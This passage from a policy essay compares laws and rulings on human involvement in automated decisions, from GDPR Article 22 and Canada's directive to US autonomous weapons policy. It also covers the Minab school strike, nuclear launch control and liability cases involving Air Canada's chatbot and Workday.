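If the officers instead took 20 minutes over each file and overturned 25 of every 100 refusals, the score would probably no longer count as a decision, because the bank would not draw strongly on it. But the officers could still miss the mixed-up record, and the van owner would no longer have her Article 22 rights against the company that made the mistake. She could still use the GDPR's general rights to see her data and have it corrected.

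The Court did not say how often officers must override a score before it stops counting as the decision. The scoring company's legal position depends on how carefully the bank's officers work, which the company can't observe, so its contract should require the bank to report how often officers depart from the score and how long they spend on each file.

### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

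The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result, in a form she can understand. A complicated formula or a description of every step does not meet this requirement. It may be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If a company says that a trade secret prevents disclosure, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case. A national law can't exclude such disclosure as a general rule.

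For the van owner, an explanation of this kind could be one sentence saying that her score would have been 655 without the €9,400 of unpaid debts on her record. She has no such debts, so she would notice the mix-up immediately. The bank would have to add that it refuses applications below 600, because the scoring company may not know the threshold. The method works less well when a score depends on many small factors, because many different changes would have raised it and someone must choose which ones to mention.

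### Proposals to change Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, say the proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into something weaker.

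A rule that forbids automated decisions except in three cases permits the same decisions as one that allows them only in those three cases. Changing from one wording to the other could still affect how judges resolve doubtful cases, but the proposal's change to what counts as "necessary" for a contract is more important. At present, the fact that a human could decide equally well is evidence that automation is not necessary. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer defeat the contract exception.

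Member states have resisted the first change but not the second. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note, presents a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions. Under the draft preamble in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in May, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

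For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposal on past disputes. According to Netzpolitik, they conclude that Uber would have had a stronger case against the deactivated drivers, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. They also expect other changes in the package to make it harder for workers to get the data they need as evidence. Uber would still have had to hear any driver who contested the decision, since the safeguards for the contract exception would remain, but the review would have come after the driver had lost the account and perhaps several weeks' income.

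The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's summary of the position, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), nor The Brussels Times's, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, mentions Article 22, so its wording may have changed since May. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by late November. The 2018 text of Article 22 remains the law until the institutions agree.

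### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. The government can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

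Britain has lifted its general ban on automating significant decisions about individuals. Organisations may automate them if they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ban still applies, with exceptions, to decisions that use sensitive data.

In Britain, then, the bank could refuse the van owner automatically without showing that this was necessary. Its main duty would be to handle her challenge properly. A quick appeal would probably help her more than an officer's routine signature, but the rule relies on people to complain. Those who lack the time or confidence are left with the wrong decision, and the bank may never learn that it made a mistake. Under the earlier rule, a conscientious officer might have caught the error without being asked.

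The word "meaningful" improves on "solely" because it makes clear that a signature isn't enough. But the test only determines whether the safeguards apply, so a bank that wants to avoid them has a reason to claim that its officers' involvement is meaningful, as Uber did.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems. It lists uses it treats as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and gives duties to both providers and deployers.

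Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Experiments can test whether this awareness helps people correct errors.

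Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them.

Under these articles, the scoring company would have to warn the bank if the score was unreliable for self-employed people, and the bank would have to choose an officer who could understand the warning and act on it. This comes close to the tracing condition in the theory of meaningful human control, because someone must know the system's limits. The articles do not require the officer to approve each refusal, so the bank could satisfy Article 26 with a supervisor who watches the results and can switch the score off, although Article 22 of the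 GDPR might still require more.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can make exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties were due to apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 in the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The AI part was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* from the Society for Computers & Law. The postponement is already in force, according to *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* from the French technology site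 Clubic. Until December 2027, a European bank's duty to involve a competent human in loan decisions comes mainly from the GDPR and financial regulation.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to making irreversibility the trigger for requiring a person to decide. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issued it to federal departments, so it doesn't bind banks. It took effect in 2019, and the government amended it on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as improving transparency, testing and senior-level accountability. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), details them, although the final text may differ in places.

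The directive covers far more than Article 22 because it doesn't require a decision to be solely automated. If a federal lending programme used the van owner's score, the directive would apply even if an officer read every file and often disagreed with the software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, published with the amendments, includes systems that only summarise a file for an officer. It leaves out software that applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, without using judgement. The directive's wider scope would remove some of the difficulty over SCHUFA, since nobody would have to prove how strongly the officers relied on the score.

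Before using a system, a department must place it at one of four impact levels. The draft describes the levels as follows.

| Level | Likely effects on people | Who takes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | Software may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | Software may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
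| III | High, difficult to reverse, possibly ongoing | A person | Deputy head, who runs the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person | Treasury Board |

Like the draft, the earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and required Treasury Board approval for Level IV systems. The draft adds that people at Levels III and IV must review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. At the two lower levels, people must help check quality and be able to override the software.

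Other duties rise with the level. One outside expert must review a Level II or III system, and two must review a Level IV system. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit or service must receive an explanation of the main factors and of how officers used the output. Under the draft, departments must also record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. The same practice would help the bank in the loan example.

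Under the directive, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme answers for all this. The draft lets the deputy head choose another *senior official* instead, whereas the earlier text allowed any person. This small change makes it harder for a department to nominate a junior employee to take the blame for a system they had little control over.

### How Canada scores irreversibility

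Departments determine the level by completing a questionnaire rather than by reading the descriptions in the table. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains the questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25 percent means Level I, up to 50 percent Level II, up to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

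Twenty of the questions, worth at most 52 points, concern the impact on people, including whether and how soon the effects can be reversed. Questions about the data are worth up to 55, so the type of data a system uses can count for more than its effect on someone. A system that received the maximum for its impact and the maximum of 8 for the type of decision, but nothing for any other risk, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 percent, which puts it at Level II. Software could then make a decision with the worst possible effects without a person's involvement. A real system of this kind would probably score points elsewhere too, but the scoring does not guarantee that an irreversible decision reaches Level III.

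Safeguards can also lower the level. The questionnaire has another 41 questions about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of these points can deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A system with 92 risk points would be at 54 percent, in Level III. The deduction would bring it down to 78.2 points, or 46 percent, in Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Good safeguards may justify less human involvement when mistakes can be corrected, but measures such as an audit trail can't undo an irreversible loss.

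The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is wrong for irreversible decisions, because a missing answer can move a system to a lower level when it should lead to more care. A simple fix would be to place any system at Level III or above if its effects on someone's life, health or liberty might be irreversible, whatever its total score.

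### Sentencing and judges

Some rules reserve a decision for the people who have traditionally made it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of a risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its method was a trade secret, and that the score described groups of people rather than him.

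The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Reports containing a score must include a warning about its limits, including concerns that such tools may wrongly classify more minority offenders as high-risk.

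The Wisconsin court asked whether the sentence could stand without the score, while the Court of Justice in SCHUFA asked how strongly the lender relied on the credit score. The Wisconsin test is easier to pass. A judge who has seen the words "high risk" can nearly always find other reasons for the sentence in a criminal record, and nobody can tell whether she would have found them persuasive without the score. France's 1978 rule for courts avoids this problem by keeping such profiles out of the decision, and current French law retains the rule in slightly different words.

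Rules on judges' use of AI generally allow it to assist but leave the decision to the judge. The AI Act treats systems that help judges research or apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble states that final decision-making must remain a human activity. China's Supreme People's Court told courts in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges and that its results are for reference only. In England and Wales, official guidance makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. This guidance is the easiest of the three to enforce through appeals, because a higher court can see the error when a judge relies on an invented precedent.

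### Doctors and insurance refusals

American states have reserved some medical decisions for licensed professionals. In California, a law that took effect in January 2025 bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. Insurers can still use software to sort or approve requests.

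A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review such refusals individually, using independent medical judgement. A Texas law of the same year bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, wholly or in part. In August 2025, Illinois barred software from making therapeutic decisions on its own or treating clients directly, though therapists may still use AI for administrative work.

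The insurance rules apply only to refusals, which makes sense because a wrong refusal is harder to undo than a wrong approval. The insurer loses money when software wrongly approves a scan, but a cancer may spread before a patient wins an appeal against a wrong refusal. By the same reasoning, the bank could automate approvals and take more care over refusals, although a loan that the customer can't afford also does harm.

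When a law limits the decision to a profession, an inspector can easily check whether the person who signed a refusal had a licence, whereas establishing "meaningful involvement" can take a court case. But a licence shows only that the doctor was qualified to judge the case, and a doctor with hundreds of refusals to sign may not have had time to judge it. Arizona's requirement for individual review addresses this weakness more directly than California's does.

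### Significance, irreversibility and profession

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant effect and no real human involvement | Decide, unless an exception applies, and then usually review on request |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, with an explicit test of meaningful involvement | Review on request, with a stricter rule for sensitive data |
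| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A use on the high-risk list | Oversee the system, with power to override or stop it |
| Canada's directive | A risk score that counts reversibility among other factors | Take the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| *Loomis* | A criminal sentence | Give independent reasons for the sentence |
| California's insurance law | A refusal of care as medically unnecessary | Decide, as a licensed professional |

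A trigger based on significance covers the most cases, but it treats very different losses alike. Article 22 of the GDPR applied to CK's phone contract, which cost €10 a month, and would also apply if software ended someone's tenancy. It doesn't distinguish between significant effects that can be undone and those that can't. Lawmakers could combine triggers based on significance and reversibility by allowing review on request when a mistake can be undone and requiring a person to decide beforehand when it can't. Canada has categories that would suit such a rule, but it converts them into points.

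Laws that reserve decisions for a particular profession cover some irreversible decisions, such as prison sentences and refusals of urgent treatment, because societies gave those decisions to judges and doctors long before they had software. These laws don't protect people affected by new kinds of decisions that no established profession makes.

Most of these rules don't cover the use of armed force. The GDPR doesn't apply to national security, the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and Canada's directive applies to the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces.

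## Rules on lethal force and nuclear weapons

The main US military rule on what a person must decide is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

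Even soldiers have taken this phrase to mean that a person must approve every strike. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against drones, said that its policy required a person "to authorize the engagement". He was wrong, according to the think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive supports CSIS's view. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the military can get such a weapon approved.

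The amount of judgement can vary because "appropriate" is a flexible word. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper saying that no single level suits every weapon, type of warfare or function. The primer adds that judgement over the use of force means that people help decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that they control it manually. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording when it reissued the directive.

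Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for two hours and destroy any tanks of a certain model. She has chosen the place, time and kind of target, but the drone identifies the tanks and attacks them. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but a model of tank is only a general class. The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon may use it if it passes a senior review.

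Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that the design takes account of risks to anyone who isn't a target. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

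Defensive weapons that an operator supervises don't need this review if they attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are also exempt. The second exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Commanders would need specific approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but nothing in the weapon's design would prevent them from doing so without it.

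The directive specifies who is responsible for building and fielding a weapon, but outsiders can see little of the process. In 2023 Pentagon officials would not say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required notice of any waiver and, until 2029, a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. These reports go to the defence committees, so the family of someone the drone killed by mistake would still have no forum of their own.

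The checks also need staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is one of the things the senior review is supposed to confirm.

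The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths during such a fast rewrite. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but that clause doesn't mention wrongful strikes.

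### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The prohibitions would apply however carefully a commander used the weapons. Under such a treaty, the commander in the example could probably still send her drone after tanks, within limits. She could not send it to hunt enemy soldiers, which the US directive would allow after a review.

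The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the law of war. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. That person therefore can't properly weigh the expected harm to civilians, which the law requires. The ban on targeting people would apply even to a predictable weapon, so it needs a further reason, such as Asaro's argument that states have a duty not to let machines start using lethal force.

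Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had until 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. On 5 September 2026 the convention's 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. They did not publish it at the time, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, so the public had to rely on accounts from people who followed the talks.

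Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text from the talks affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. This goes further than the US directive, which mentions only judgement. But the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without traceability, an investigator may not be able to find out why a weapon attacked a particular vehicle.

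The Straits Times reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The American position is odd, because the Pentagon's own directive covers design and development and requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain. Washington seems to accept these duties as policy it can change, but not as part of an international agreement.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for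 negotiations. Human Rights Watch had counted 70 supporters among the convention's members, a majority, but the convention works by consensus.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more, most of them under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated it from the compound for about ten years.

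The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and suggests targets and weapons. Military Times reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Most public knowledge of them comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's account appears in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The table matches the officials' statements to the steps of a targeting chain.

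| Link in the chain | Who could answer for it | What press accounts say about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what a site is | The head of the agency that keeps the target database | An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system with no connection to the database |
| Buying the software and dividing the work | Pentagon purchasing officials, and Palantir under its contract | Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence |
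| Setting the pace | The president and the defense secretary | The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets |
| Proposing and ranking targets | The head of the targeting staff | Staff relied too heavily on Maven |
| Checking for civilians | The officers in charge of verification, legal review and civilian protection | The Pentagon had cut civilian-protection staff, although images showed a playground and separate entrances |
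| Approving the strike | The commander with authority over it | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, says humans make the final decisions |
| Launching the missiles | The commander of the unit that fired | Two missiles hit the school |
| Investigating and reporting | The defense secretary | The full findings remain unpublished |

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike because people had fed Maven outdated data. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

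These statements could all be true, in which case the staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, while Palantir didn't think that was its job. The bank in the loan example had the same problem when its staff assumed the provider was monitoring for errors. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies, according to Bloomberg's source. Such a check was therefore probably feasible before the strike, and whoever divided the work between staff and software should have to explain why nobody was doing it.

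In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had checked it. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar letter days before. Later a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report isn't binding, and the United States has denied the findings, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Neither the lawmakers nor the mission has been able to make the Pentagon publish its investigation.

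Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented the strike. If a person selected the building and the missiles flew to its coordinates, the weapon was semi-autonomous and needed no senior review. Maven itself may fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-run process from intelligence to strike as a weapon system. That could have brought Maven under review before the war.

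Requiring a person to approve every strike would not have helped either if, as Cooper says, people already made the final decisions. The ICRC's proposed bans apply to autonomous weapons, so they wouldn't have covered this strike. Sparrow's argument about weapons for which nobody can answer doesn't apply either, because people at every step could answer for their own part. Under the theory of meaningful human control, the process failed because it didn't respond to the fact that the building was a school.

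A more useful rule would reserve target checks for people. An officer would have to compare each planned target with recent images and sign to confirm the check, and could remove the target from the list. The law of war already requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and this rule would identify the person who takes that precaution.

### The argument from speed

The military objection to more human checks is that they take too long. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A drone that loses its radio link can't receive human approval. The US government also argues that automated targeting can be more accurate and kill fewer civilians.

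The argument from speed is strong for a ship defending itself against missiles, a use that the directive already exempts from senior review. It is much weaker for Minab, where the United States chose the day of the attack and the building could not move. Delaying the attack to check the school again would have done little harm and could have revealed the mistake, so the option value of waiting was high.

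American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. People could have had longer than that to check each target, since many teams work at once and much of the work happens beforehand. If a second team needed half an hour to compare each target with recent images, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Working in continuous shifts, 21 teams could finish in a day, or seven teams in three days. At that rate, whether every target gets checked depends mainly on staffing and planning.

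Striking more targets a day also produces more errors. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, striking 1,000 a day instead of 100 means ten mistakes a day instead of one. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. This makes quick approval of Maven's suggestions look risky, though it doesn't explain Minab, where the fault was an old record. A Ukrainian drone maker, Ihor Matviyuk, told the paper that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because most are camouflaged.

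The reply doesn't fully answer the argument. Some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, may be gone in ten minutes, and they may kill people if a commander waits to strike. In those cases she has to set the limits beforehand, and she can do that well only if she knows how often the software makes mistakes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how the military uses its software. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These safeguards evidently did not prevent Claude from ranking targets inside Maven for people to approve.

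In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using the company's products. The June memorandum made the underlying demand general policy. It directs agencies to make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on.

The government has a point about accountability, because commanders answer to elected leaders and a software company does not. An army also can't rely on a system that its supplier might switch off during a battle. But the provider may know better than any commander where its model fails, and "any lawful use" sets few limits when the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. If suppliers can't restrict risky uses, an accountability map should at least record their warnings and name the officer who decided to go ahead.

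Courts have ruled differently on the two designations, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery.

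On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands until the court acts. The case is about how the government may treat a supplier, so it won't settle how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs.

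### Nuclear launch

Governments agree more about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The following month Congress declared, in the annual defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Both are policy statements, and neither provides a way to check whether a government complies.

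In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution. As in the talks on autonomous weapons, the United States opposed an international text on a principle it had accepted at home.

A rule that requires human control only over the launch does not cover the warnings that lead to it. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2025 act mentions only executing them. A president with a few minutes to respond depends heavily on the warning system, so a false alarm could make the final human decision little more than a formality.

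The usual example of human judgement at the warning stage is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

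Hypothetical figures illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Suppose also that 1 in 50 real attacks would start with as few missiles as the system reported, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds that the alarm is real then fall to about 1 in 2,500. The case shows that a person can supply reasoning that the designers left out, though a program given the same figures would have reached the same result, so it doesn't prove that only a person could have caught the error.

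One case also can't show how often people would judge correctly. Petrov later said he had thought there was about an even chance that the alarm was real. If officers in his position judged correctly only half the time, the incident would still have had an even chance of ending well. He had no authority to launch anything, so his superiors might have caught the error even if he had reported an attack. An officer who tends to doubt alarms may also doubt a real one.

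The better argument for reserving nuclear launch decisions for people is that nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and a mistaken launch could kill millions. Waiting for the radar took minutes and gave Petrov's superiors the missing information. A rule protecting this step would require independent confirmation of any warning and name an officer with the authority to call it doubtful.

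## Court rulings and liability law on who pays for harm

When someone has been harmed, a court usually has to decide who pays, which is a narrower question than who deserves the blame. In three recent North American cases, the defendants argued that responsibility lay with the software itself, the customers who used it, and a driver who should have been watching the road. None of these defences has yet got a defendant out of a case, although two of the cases are unfinished.

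### The chatbot that gave the wrong answer

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could book at the ordinary price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

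Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it as for any other page. Air Canada also said that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

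Rivers found the airline negligent because it owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not make it liable for every wrong answer, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still argue that it had been careful. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Rivers did not consider whether a chatbot's supplier could also be liable.

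### When the software supplier is the employer's agent

The main issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a supplier is liable. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and got none. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that the rejections often came within minutes, frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

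American discrimination law mainly applies to employers, but the statutes Mobley relies on also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that she accepted that Workday might be an agent, since the employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants. The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned similarly in SCHUFA, when it asked how strongly lenders relied on a score.

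Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she has not decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its software disadvantaged anyone.

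In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse a wider class that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that because each customer chooses which features to use and how to set them, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

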